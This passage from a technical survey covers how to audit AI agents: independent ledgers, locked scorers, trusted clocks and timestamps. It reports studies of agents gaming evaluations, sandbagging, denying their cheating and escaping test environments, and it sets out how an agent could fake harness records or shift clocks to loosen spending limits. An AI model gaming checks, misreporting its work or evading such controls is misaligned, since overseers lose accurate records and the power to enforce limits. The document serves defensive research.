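As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose a second record of the same events, kept by a party outside the harness. Any harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so they recorded both. One program logged every request to the model and every reply, and another logged every process that started and every file that changed. The harness cannot edit the resulting ledger.

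Two mechanical checks then compare the ledger with the harness's record:

1. Look for each item of the ledger's model traffic in the record. A missing item is an omission.
2. Look for each item of the record in the ledger. An item without a counterpart is a fabrication or a rewrite.

In the running example, the ledger would contain the agent's order for $60 of toner. If the log is missing that order, the first check reports the omission. If the log contains a refund that no tool returned, the second check reports the refund. Both checks are necessary because either error produces the same false total of $370.

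The comparison needs a rule for each record format, 15 to 26 lines of code, that splits the file into items, and exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself. These exemptions could hide real tampering or be tailored to the test data, so the strongest test is one in which the researchers fixed every rule before any records existed, as they did for the GPT-5.5 runs.

| Records | Alterations caught | Clean records flagged in error |
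|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, cline and opencode, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The first check also reported gaps in 15 of the 84 clean records, but these were real omissions, because SWE-agent's own records were missing calls. When the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different task, the checks flagged every one, so leniency does not explain the absence of false alarms.

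They also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to slip one fabrication into each of 100 records. The check caught all 65 fabrications that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine passage, because it tested only whether a passage had ever occurred. A repaired check, which lets most ledger entries account for only one item in the record, caught all 50 attempts in a second round.

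Duplicate entries matter more in a running total than in a description of a coding session. If a genuine $60 refund is entered twice, the total ends up $60 too low. Even the repaired check allows a harness to store the same tool output twice, which some harnesses do for good reasons. A spending ledger would therefore need a unique number for each transaction.

### Where the ledger is blind

A ledger of model traffic can record a false result if the harness sends the model the same false result. Dai and colleagues created this case by changing failed test results to passes before either the model or the record received them. The model side of the ledger then contained the false passes, but the environment side had stored the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. For a payment, an exit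 code would show that the purchasing program finished but not how much it spent.

The ledger has only the exit code for the last tool output of a run, because that output never goes back to the model. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 runs was to such an output. The checks also don't cover the prompts that a harness writes, since no other party witnesses them.

The ledger also has to be independent in practice. In the GPT-5.5 runs, each harness could reach the outside world only through the logging program, and its database account could not write the other side's entries. But whoever operates the ledger can still rewrite it, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in those runs. Every copy matched the ledger exactly. For cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls.

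The study tested short programming tasks under a single operator, so its catch rates may not apply to a trading account that runs for months. A second writer also does not solve input tampering, because a false price from the agent's price tool would appear in both records.

### Better readers and stricter formats

One objection is that a better reader would make the second writer unnecessary. Stronger models than the three examiners now exist, and they would probably catch more careless changes. But a standard result in statistics limits every reader. Let D be the share of altered records that a reader flags and F the share of clean records. Then

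D − F ≤ T

where T, the total variation distance, measures how far the probabilities of altered and clean records differ. If the harness drops the toner and the rest of the log looks just like an ordinary day without toner, T is zero. Any reader, however capable, will then flag both kinds of log equally often.

Better methods of reading an agent's report help when there is something to compare the report with. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks each claim in the report against the log of the agent's actions. It scored 93% on a combined measure of accuracy, about 13 points higher than simply asking the same model. The detector can catch false reports, but it relies on the log being accurate and can't detect when the log itself is false.

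Another objection is that developers could require more complete and better protected logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, and asks deployers to add tamper-evidence and log protection. These requirements are sensible, but a hash chain like the one on the 28 false aider records could arguably satisfy the tamper-evidence requirement. In a benchmark of 64 cases, Solozobov's *DEMM-Bench* (2026) found that scoring methods that only checked whether an audit record was present systematically overstated what the evidence could establish.

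Stricter formats make the two accounts easier to compare. Opencode keeps its record in a database, and the researchers' original script misread the exported text and detected only 3 of 8 omissions. After they decoded the export correctly, the same check detected all 8. Numbered entries also help, because a gap in the numbers can reveal a later deletion, but they don't help with an event that the harness never numbered.

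Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, gives a simple measure of completeness:

C = M / N

N is the number of events that the log should contain, and M is the number of those events that have a valid entry. If the agent made 12 purchases and the log has valid entries for 11, then C, which is M/N, is about 0.92. N has to come from an independent source. If the auditor takes N from the log itself, N is also 11, so C is 1 and the missing purchase goes unnoticed. For the spending limit, N could come from the bank's list of the company's settled payments or from receipts signed by the services the agent pays.

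## Performance metrics and the tests that produce them

A bank can independently count an agent's purchases because every payment passes through it. No one has a similar count of the agent's mistakes, so someone has to set a test and score the answers, and a limit on performance is only as reliable as that test.

### Three things to protect

Performance limits often decide whether an agent gets more freedom. The rule "deploy only if no worse than the reference" has the form

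b − m ≤ θ

where m is the agent's score, b is the reference score, and θ is zero or a small shortfall that the operator tolerates.

In the running example, suppose the company will let the agent approve invoices without review if it meets the error limit on a test of 1,000 invoices: at most 42 wrong, against 40 for staff. The agent's real error rate is 60 per 1,000, but it can still pass if any of three things is faulty:

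- Scoring code: the program that marks the answers counts blank answers as correct, so it reports only 41 errors.
- Test data: the agent has already seen the answers to the test invoices and gets only 20 wrong. On new invoices it would still get 60 per 1,000 wrong.
- Reference score: the file of staff results shows 58 errors instead of 40, which raises the agent's allowance to 60.

Each fault can come from tampering or from an honest mistake. The scoring code needs particular care when the company reuses a stored staff score. If someone later loosens the marking, the agent's recorded errors fall while the stored staff errors stay at 40. The company can avoid this by keeping the staff's answers and marking them again whenever it tests the agent.

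### Locking the scorer and the test data

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured what happens when an agent can reach the scoring code and the test data. Their benchmark gives an agent a folder with a training program, a scoring program and data, and asks it to improve a machine-learning model's score. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of short texts. The agents used two small open models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, both far weaker than current models.

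Each run starts with a fresh copy of the folder. The agent proposes edits, the benchmark's software applies them, and the training and scoring programs run while a log records which files they open. The software then compares the reported metric, from the scoring program in the folder, with the true metric, from a separate reference program. A changed hash of the scoring program counts as evidence of tampering, and a logged read of the test data during training as evidence of leakage.

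A difference between the two metrics does not by itself count as cheating. In control runs with no edits and no locks, the metrics disagreed in 7 of 120 runs with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen.

Atinafu and Cohen compared four trust regimes, first with a scripted attacker that tried both routes and then with agents told only to improve the score. The results were the same for both models.

| Regime | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Unscripted runs compromised |
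|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Locking the scorer means computing the score with a clean copy that the agent cannot edit. This does not prevent leakage, because a model trained on the test answers still gets a high score from an unaltered scorer. The reported and true metrics then agree, but both are misleading. Blocking access to the test data prevents leakage, but the agent can still change the program that reports the score.

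The rate of one half needs some caution because it pools two unscripted agents, each with 120 runs per regime and model. If one agent always edited the scoring program and the other never did, the pooled rate would be exactly 50%. An exact even split is unlikely to arise by chance. If every run were an independent coin toss, 240 runs would split evenly about 5% of the time, and two such sets would both do so about 0.3% of the time. The difference between the agents remains an inference, because Atinafu and Cohen give no separate figures for them and may have rounded.

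If the inference is right, the 50% depends on which two agents the researchers chose, and adding a third that never edits would have lowered it to 33%. The 240 runs would also provide little more information than two observations. So the figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent will tamper with an editable scorer.

Tests of stronger agents support the same conclusion. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents test files that the agents could edit. On 145 problems with sound tests, two agents never altered the files before testing, and the third, Gemini CLI, did so once.

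The zeros under a locked scorer are more reliable, though they follow partly from the design, because the software ignores the agent's copy of the scoring program. The lock raised the median running time by 25% to 31% with unscripted agents, compared with about 2% in control runs where both protections were on. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger increase to extra rounds of scoring and checking. The extra time would hardly matter for a test that a company runs once before deployment.

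None of the four regimes protects a reference score, because the tasks reward the highest score. The benchmark also leaves out agents that break out of their folder or exploit the operating system. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July 2026. On July 19, agents that had reached the company's own research computers changed evaluation settings, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The related attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, Greenblatt reports.

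### How often agents interfere

Rates of cheating depend heavily on the task. o3's rate was 0.7% on one suite of tasks, but METR found that it cheated in every run on one task from another suite. When METR told o3 that the work would help scientists and had real-world consequences, the model still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR considered that prompt somewhat contrived and could not rule out that o3 would have behaved differently if it had believed the stakes were real. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

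These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models differ widely. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The shares range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The developer is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

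In Gray Swan's figures, cheating includes tampering with scores, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

Even the low rates add up over many tasks. An agent with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each task would have about an 80% chance of cheating at least once in 200 tasks. Real cheating probably clusters in certain kinds of task, so an operator would learn more from testing the agent on the work it will do.

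Cheating can change scores enough to reverse a deployment decision. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. They passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. If the reference score were 35%, an average model would pass only by cheating. Strict instructions and warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when given them. Such instructions are therefore worth including, but they can't replace technical barriers to cheating.

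Tests of single agents may also underestimate how often agents cheat in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% cheated. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A company that finds one agent cheating on its invoice test should therefore reject the result and remove the example from any record other agents can read.

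Asking an agent whether it cheated is an unreliable check. When METR showed o3 one of its own plans to cheat and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated and that most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

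### Where the reference score comes from

A reference based on human work can also be wrong. METR pays people to attempt its tasks and rewards good results, and it knows of only one person who cheated in the way the models do. But it also found that people occasionally failed to start their clocks on time. If an employee takes 60 minutes to process a batch of invoices but starts the clock 10 minutes late, the recorded time is 50 minutes. A rule that the agent must be no slower than staff would then be too strict. An employee who times their own work is self-reporting, just as an agent would be, so the company needs somebody else to run the clock.

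Companies may also use the previous agent's score as the reference, which is too high if that agent cheated. Kouremetis found that cheating inflated some models' scores by as much as five times. Suppose an old agent scored 40% but solved only 25% of its tasks honestly. If a new agent must score at least as high, one that honestly solves 35% fails despite being better, while one that cheats may pass. An agent can also lower a future reference by doing badly on purpose, which is a form of baseline shifting.

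Even an honest reference is uncertain, because it comes from a sample. If staff get 4% of all invoices wrong, about 19 in 20 random samples of 1,000 will contain between 28 and 52 errors. The agent's allowance could then be from 29 to 54, even though the staff's work hasn't changed. The 5% tolerance in the company's rule adds only two errors to the expected 40, much less than this random variation. To measure the difference between agent and staff to within two errors per 1,000, the company would need separate samples of about 74,000 invoices each. Testing both on the same invoices would reduce that number, because a hard invoice tends to cause errors by both.

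This uncertainty lets whoever draws the sample influence the limit. If that person takes five random samples of 1,000 and reports the one in which staff did worst, the expected staff score is about 47 errors and the agent's allowance is 49. Every invoice and mark in that sample would be accurate. A certifier can prevent this by settling which sample will be used before anyone sees the results.

### Faulty tests

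Mistakes in a test can give agents a reason to cheat. The experiment by Gabor and colleagues included 145 problems with sound tests and nine whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. OpenAI's Codex wrote the expected answers into its program for four of the nine, but for only one of the 145. Nine problems are a small sample, but Claude Code and Gemini CLI also did this much more often when the tests were faulty.

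*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models on programming problems that each included one deliberately wrong test. A model could pass every test only by submitting an answer it could see was wrong, but it could also decline to submit. Models often submitted programs that passed the wrong test, and the option to decline reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. If an answer key contains an error, a deployment rule based on test results can therefore reject an agent that does the work correctly and approve one that copies the error.

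Hidden tests are a common defence against agents that hard-code the expected answers, but they have the same weaknesses as visible ones. Gabor and colleagues hid up to ten tests per problem from the agents. The tests covered too narrow a range of cases, so in three instances Claude Code passed all of them, including the hidden ones, with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem.

A scoring program can also produce badly wrong results even when no agent interferes with it. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and update a database. The scorer judges whether an agent succeeded by comparing its final database with the one that a reference solution produces. The version Chen studied ran the reference solution in the agent's own database and did not restore that database afterwards.

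Chen's harness requested a second score after the session ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the scorer compared that solution with itself. The first score was unaffected because the scorer had already recorded the agent's result. Correcting the fault across 4,320 runs reduced the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%.

The correction lowered agents' scores by 24 to 34 percentage points and changed which agent ranked first. Comparing two agents would cancel only the error they shared, which could leave a distortion of up to 10 points. If agents were compared with a correctly scored human baseline, none of the error would cancel, and an agent could appear up to 34 points better than it was.

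### Testing the scorer itself

Chen developed eight checks for scorers, and several would work for the company's invoice test:

1. Submit no useful answers. The scorer should fail them.
2. Submit answers that are known to be correct. The scorer should pass them.
3. Score the same answers twice. The results should match, and the stored answers should not change.
4. Score several sets of answers in a different order. No result should change.

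To test the checks, Chen planted 21 faults in each of three scorers, two of which use the same underlying code. Of the 63 faults, 57 detectably changed the scorer's behaviour, and the checks caught 54 of those. All three misses involved a scorer that hides its own internal errors. The checks raised no alarms on the unaltered scorers. Chen designed both the faults and the checks, so the catch rate may be lower for faults that nobody anticipated. The checks also miss a scorer that is too lenient with numbers, such as one that accepts an invoice total a few dollars off. A separate set of deliberately wrong totals would test for that.

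Many tests now use a language model as the judge, which can only assess what it receives. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that converted records of agents' work into text for a judge. The conversion left out every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps under review appeared blank. The hashes still matched because nobody had changed the texts after the conversion, and both programs that checked the texts reported no problems.

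Some judges gave verdicts on the blank steps anyway. One configuration, using GPT-5.6 Luna, marked 22 of 27 blank steps as errors although the agent's actions had been correct. Another, using Claude Opus 5, abstained at least once on every blank step, which might have warned a careful operator. Neither configuration identified the missing tool calls. In the invoice test, a similar fault could lead a judge to grade an agent's answers without seeing them.

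Xia and colleagues propose four requirements for a judge's input. The conversion must keep the content the judge needs, the checks must cover every requirement assigned to them, a failed check must stop the process, and the judge must read exactly the data that passed. They planted 19 faults in their own system and added controls based on these four requirements. The controls stopped 18 faults before any text reached a stand-in for the judge. The other fault was an out-of-date script that never ran.

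One of the two checking programs contained a comparison that could not fail, because it computed the expected hash from a text it had just loaded and compared it with a second hash of the same text. Both programs also accepted a tool result that had no matching tool call. Different people can write two checkers and still miss the same fault if they work from the same plan, as happened here. A company that hires a second certifier for its invoice test would therefore learn more by asking that certifier to work out independently what the test needs to check.

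## Clocks and trusted timestamps

The company would not want to rely on one invoice test forever, so a pass might let the agent approve invoices for only 90 days. That permission depends on a clock as well as a score. Many other limits on money and permissions also depend on a clock, and an agent that can change the clock can loosen them without altering any other record.

### Limits that hide a clock

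*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes signed agent permissions that rely on the time in several ways. Each permission is valid for a set period, can be limited to certain times of day, and can cap the total an agent pays during the period. The enforcer also does not act if its list of cancelled permissions is too old.

The helpful error depends on the limit:

| Limit | Condition for going ahead | Clock error that helps the agent |
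|---|---|---|
| Deadline of two hours | Now − start ≤ 2 hours | Clock falls behind after the start |
| Daily allowance of $500 | Today's spending + next purchase ≤ $500 | Clock moves ahead to a new day |
| Cooling-off period of 24 hours before paying a new supplier | Now − time added ≥ 24 hours | Clock moves ahead after the supplier is added |
| Permission that lasts 90 days | Now ≤ expiry | Clock falls behind |

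An enforcer therefore can't make all the limits safe by running its clock slightly fast or slow. Using the same clock for every limit gives some protection, because an error that loosens the allowance tightens the deadline. But an agent that controls the clock could move it ahead for one purchase and then back.

### Windows and resets

The spending limit in the running example covers any 24-hour period. If the company had instead capped spending at $500 per calendar day, the agent could spend $500 at 23:59 and another $500 at 00:01, for a total of $1,000 within two minutes.

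A sliding window prevents this by adding up the purchases made in the previous 24 hours. At 00:01 the total is still $500, and the agent has to wait until 23:59 that evening to spend more. Over 30 days both rules allow $15,000, so the difference matters mainly when a fault or an attack could drain the account quickly.

Neither rule works if the agent can set the clock one day ahead. Under the calendar-day cap, the total resets to zero. Under the sliding window, every earlier purchase appears to be more than 24 hours old and no longer counts. Either way, the agent gets another $500, and it can repeat this by moving the clock ahead another day.

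Setting the clock back can also work, because a sliding window that counts only purchases between t − 24 hours and t ignores those that now appear to lie in the future. The enforcer can prevent this by storing the latest time it has read and refusing to act on an earlier one. But if the clock ever jumps a day ahead, the agent can't spend anything for a day after somebody corrects it.

A calendar-day cap also depends on the time zone. At 14:00 in New York in winter, it is 04:00 the next day in Tokyo, so an agent that can change the machine's time zone can get a new allowance without changing the clock. Defining the day in UTC, the international time standard, removes this problem.

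### Wall clocks and monotonic clocks

A wall clock gives the date and time of day. An administrator can set it, and it may jump when the machine corrects it against a network source. A monotonic clock counts forward from an arbitrary point, such as when the machine started, and isn't affected by changes to the wall clock. It suits the two-hour limit because the enforcer only has to subtract one reading from another. But it can't show whether a permission has expired, and it normally restarts when the machine does. On Linux, the usual monotonic clock also stops while the machine is suspended.

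An enforcer can combine the two. It takes one trusted wall-clock reading, T₀, when the monotonic clock shows M₀. Later, when the monotonic clock shows M, the current time is

T₀ + (M − M₀)

Changing the machine's wall clock then doesn't affect the limit. An ordinary computer clock may drift by a couple of seconds a day, so daily limits need only an occasional new trusted reading.

A monotonic clock doesn't help if the agent can edit the stored start reading, or restart the harness and receive another two hours. The enforcer needs its own clock and record of the start. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) used this arrangement to measure how long agents work. A supervisor program outside the agent's container started a monotonic timer when it delivered the task and stopped it when the session ended. The agent could check the time inside the container but could not see or change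 the supervisor's measurement.

The enforcer must also make sure the agent stops. When Li and colleagues tested Claude Code's tool for stopping background tasks, the tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. A correct timer alone would not have enforced a two-hour limit on that process.

### False times from notes and tools

Li and colleagues also tested whether false times would change what agents do. They ran Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all with the same model, on tasks such as deciding whether a certificate needed renewal or whether a freeze on software changes had ended.

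In 30 runs, a note that the agent read contained a false date. This changed no decisions, because the agents checked the date with a shell command. In another 15 runs, a tool returned a false time, and the agents always accepted it. In 15 control runs, the tool returned the true time and the agents used the correct date, which shows that they were relying on the tool.

These results support a narrower claim than that any text can change an agent's idea of the time. They also come from few runs. If the 30 runs with notes count as one sample, they are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 11%. The model's habit of checking the machine's clock protected the agents from the note, but an agent without a shell cannot do this, and checking would not help if the clock itself were wrong.

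Li and colleagues recommend that the harness supply the time through a channel the model cannot override, and that code outside the model make every decision that depends on the time. In the running example, this is safe only if the agent can't alter the harness.

### How well agents judge elapsed time

An agent can also misjudge the time when nobody is deceiving it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave three agents 222 tasks and asked them to work for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours.

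| Agent | Finished within 5% of the requested time | Finished late | Typical factor of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 41% | 2.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 48% | 1.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 34% | 1.18 |

Fable usually ran over on the shortest requests and stopped early on the longest. Most of Astra's errors were small overruns. The instruction asked the agents to work for the full period but did not forbid them to continue past it, so a clear order to stop might produce fewer overruns.

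The agents estimated the length of a finished run well when the session contained clues such as timestamps in tool output. When the researchers removed those clues, Sol went from being typically off by a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.38, and the other two agents reached about 2.6. For Sol and Astra, most of the error came from short question-answering tasks. The agents seem to work out elapsed time from the text in the session, so anyone who can change that text may be able to change the estimate.

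Earlier models both overestimated and underestimated how long tasks took, so an operator could not simply apply a correction. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o typically predicted that tasks would take four to six times longer than they did. But after some tasks that ran for 10 minutes, GPT-4o reported 30 seconds. If the company's harness relied on reports like that, a two-hour limit could allow 40 hours of work.

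Showing agents how much time remains helps them work within a time limit. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job offer. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns, and when it was in seconds, they often did much better if they could see the time remaining. In *Why can't agents tell the time?* (2026), Cockayne reports that a coding agent claimed to have used about 50 minutes of a 90-minute allowance after roughly four minutes. Cockayne then wrote small programs that read the system clock and regularly insert the remaining time into the agent's context. This helps an agent that is trying to keep to time, but the company would still need a separate timer to enforce the limit.

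Elapsed time is also weak evidence of work. In 14 of 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until time was up. If a rule required an agent to spend at least 30 minutes reviewing each large payment, the agent could satisfy it by finishing early and sleeping for the remaining time.

### Linked timestamps

An enforcer's timer can stop an agent today, but months later an auditor may need to know when someone made a record. Suppose the account peaks at $120,000 on 3 March and then falls to $107,000. The agent replaces the peak in the state file with $110,000 and leaves the date as 3 March. The auditor can't rely on the date, because the agent could have written that too.

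*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) first describes a service that keeps a dated copy of every document. This exposes the documents to the service and requires a lot of storage. In the improved version, clients send only a hash, and the service adds the time and signs both. The service then never sees the document and doesn't have to store anything, but it could still sign a false time for a client who paid it to.

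Their solution links each certificate to the one before. For the nth request, the service signs

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)

where tₙ is the time, IDₙ identifies the client, and yₙ is the hash of the client's document. The link, Lₙ, comes from the previous certificate:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

where H is a hash function. After handling the next request, the service also tells the client who made it. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask that next client for theirs, which must contain yₙ, and can continue along the chain.

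The service can't give a document a future date, because the certificate would need hashes from requests that haven't arrived yet. It can't backdate one either, because other clients already hold the certificates that followed the earlier date, and those don't contain the document's hash. Its only remaining way to cheat is to create a fake chain longer than the most suspicious challenger would check. Linking shows only that a document was stamped between its neighbours in the chain, so it dates documents more precisely when the service receives many requests.

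Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service. A pseudorandom calculation on the document's hash determines which k clients must sign the time. Someone who wants a false timestamp has to keep trying new documents until all k selected clients are dishonest. If a share ε of clients is dishonest, this takes about ε⁻ᵏ attempts, or ten billion when 10% are dishonest and k = 10. An advantage of this scheme for baselines in general is that the agent cannot choose its own certifiers.

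### The RFC 3161 exchange

The common standard for trusted timestamps, RFC 3161, uses a central service called a time-stamping authority. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the exchange. To stamp the record of its peak, the company would follow these steps:

1. The company hashes the record and sends the authority the hash, the name of the hash function and, preferably, a nonce to rule out old replies.
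2. The authority checks that it accepts the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It does not see the record.
3. The authority returns a token containing the same hash and nonce, the time in UTC, and a serial number that it never uses again. It signs the token with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
4. The company checks the signature, the hash and the nonce, and rejects the token if any of them is wrong. It also checks that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate.

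The serial number identifies each token, even after the authority's system has crashed and restarted. A token can also give the accuracy of its time. When two tokens are each accurate to one second, an auditor can normally tell which came first only if their times differ by more than two seconds.

A token with time T proves that the record existed by T, within the stated accuracy, as long as the authority is honest and its key is safe. It does not prove that the record was created at T, because, as *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) points out, someone could create data and hold it for years before getting a timestamp. The token also does not prove that the record is true, because the authority does not check whether the recorded peak is correct.

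A token also doesn't show that the record is the only version. On 3 March, the agent could get timestamps for two records, with peaks of $120,000 and $110,000, and later present whichever suits it. The authority can't detect this, because it receives only hashes and its tokens don't identify the requester. The enforcer should therefore receive one token per day directly from the authority and keep it where the agent can't replace it.

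Regular stamping makes this much harder to exploit. Haber and Stornetta suggested that businesses stamp a log of the day's documents every evening, before anyone knows which will later be inconvenient. If the company stamps its peak every day, an agent that first tries to lower the recorded peak on 20 March is too late to change the record of 3 March. An agent that plans ahead could still record a false peak from the start.

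Stamping many records together saves money, but Brömme notes that it weakens the evidence of when each record existed. With one timestamp an hour, an operator has up to an hour to rewrite an entry before it is stamped. Racioppi acknowledges this gap in Mandato, which stamps its log at intervals, and suggests shorter intervals or a second signer.

Anyone who steals a timestamping authority's signing key can create tokens with any date, and Adams and colleagues warn that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key. An independent record of the tokens the authority issued may help separate genuine ones from forgeries. Getting a token from each of two authorities also reduces the risk, because a thief would need both keys.

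### Certifying a duration

A timestamp gives the latest time a record could have been created, and a fresh unpredictable value in the record gives the earliest. If the enforcer generates a random number at 09:00 and the record contains it, nobody could have finished the record before 09:00. Haber and Stornetta's links work the same way, because the hashes in each certificate come from requests that nobody could have known in advance.

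Using both bounds at the start and end of a job gives its duration. Suppose the enforcer issues a random value at time A₁, the start record includes it, and an authority stamps that record at B₁. The end record includes a second value, issued at A₂, and receives its stamp at B₂. The time D between the two records must satisfy

A₂ − B₁ ≤ D ≤ B₂ − A₁

For example:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Enforcer issues the first value (A₁) | 09:00:00 |
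| Authority stamps the start record (B₁) | 09:00:05 |
| Enforcer issues the second value (A₂) | 10:58:00 |
| Authority stamps the end record (B₂) | 10:58:10 |

D is then between 1:57:55 and 1:58:10, which is within the two-hour limit. If each time could be wrong by one second, the range widens by two seconds at each end.

This certifies the time between two records, but the agent could have started work at 08:30 and asked for the first value at 09:00. To limit the work itself, the enforcer has to withhold something the agent needs, such as the task or access to its tools, until it issues the first value, and then cut off access at the end.

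To show that a cooling-off period has passed, the company needs only two of the four times. Suppose an authority timestamps a new supplier's details at 10:00 on Monday, and the payment order contains a random value issued at 10:05 on Tuesday. The details existed by the time they were stamped, and nobody could have completed the order before the random value was issued, so at least 24 hours and five minutes passed between the two.

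### Authenticated network time

Enforcers and timestamping authorities also have to get the time from somewhere. Most computers use the Network Time Protocol (NTP). A client sends a request at t₁ by its own clock. The server receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃ by the server's clock, and the reply arrives at t₄ by the client's clock. The client estimates how far its clock is behind as

[(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2

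*NTP Extention with Khronos* (Rozen-Schiff, 2024) explains that an attacker can shift a client's clock by interfering with traffic between the client and its time server or by compromising the server. Network Time Security addresses the first problem. *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol* (Franke, Sibold and colleagues) specifies that the client and server first agree on keys over an encrypted connection, then use them to authenticate the time messages. An attacker without the keys can't forge or alter the server's reply.

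An attacker can still delay a signed reply without invalidating its signature. The NTP calculation assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If an attacker holds back a genuine reply for 10 seconds, the client records its arrival time, t₄, 10 seconds late and sets its clock about five seconds slow. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, lists delay as a separate threat in its security requirements for time protocols.

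The error can't exceed half the round-trip time, as long as the server's time is correct. A client that rejects replies slower than two seconds will therefore be wrong by at most one second. An error that small hardly matters for a daily spending limit, though it could matter for a rule about which of two trades came first. For timestamps, Adams and colleagues likewise advise clients that have a nonce but no clock to treat slow replies as suspect. Without a cut-off, an attacker could hold back a reply for six hours, and the client would accept a time six hours old.

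Authentication also doesn't show that the server's time is right. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2025) describes a newer protocol that lets clients collect evidence against servers that give the wrong time. It is designed to provide approximate time even to a client that has no idea what time it is. The client asks several servers in turn and derives each new nonce from the previous signed reply, which proves the order of the replies. If the first server replies 12:10 and the second then replies 12:00, each claiming to be accurate within 10 seconds, at least one must be wrong. The client can show both signed replies to anyone, and replies from more servers can help identify the faulty one.

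In March 2026, Roughtime was awaiting publication as an experimental standard, so a company adopting it can expect less support than it would get for NTP. Neither protocol protects an enforcer running on a machine the agent can administer, because the agent could reset the clock after each correction.

### Log time and stolen keys

Clocks also determine whether a signature still counts after someone steals the key. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the services an agent uses sign receipts and publish them in a transparency log. The service writes a time in each receipt, and the log assigns its own time when it adds the receipt.

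Suppose a thief steals a supplier's key on 1 June and the supplier revokes it on 5 June. On 10 June, the thief signs a receipt for a $60 refund that never happened and dates it 20 May. An enforcer that relied on the receipt's date would accept it because that date is before the theft. Sello instead compares the revocation time with the time the log added the receipt. The log added it on 10 June, after the revocation, so the enforcer rejects it.

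Forged receipts that the thief publishes between 1 and 5 June still pass. If the supplier learns when the theft happened, it could set the revocation time back to 1 June, but this would also invalidate honest receipts from those four days. Figuera recommends that services submit receipts in the background to avoid delaying the agent, so the rule can also reject an honest receipt that was signed just before a revocation but reached the log just after it.

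Figuera presents the use of log time for revocation as new to transparency logs and agent receipts. Adams and colleagues described the underlying idea in 2001 for ordinary digital signatures. In their method, a signature is timestamped soon after signing and accepted only if any revocation came later than the time in the timestamp token.

The log's times still depend on trusting its operator, who could help the thief by backdating the receipt to 4 June. But new entries can only go at the end of the log, so the receipt would have to come after entries from 9 June. Anyone who kept the log's signed hash from that day could show that the receipt was not yet in the log.

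## Budgets and high-water marks

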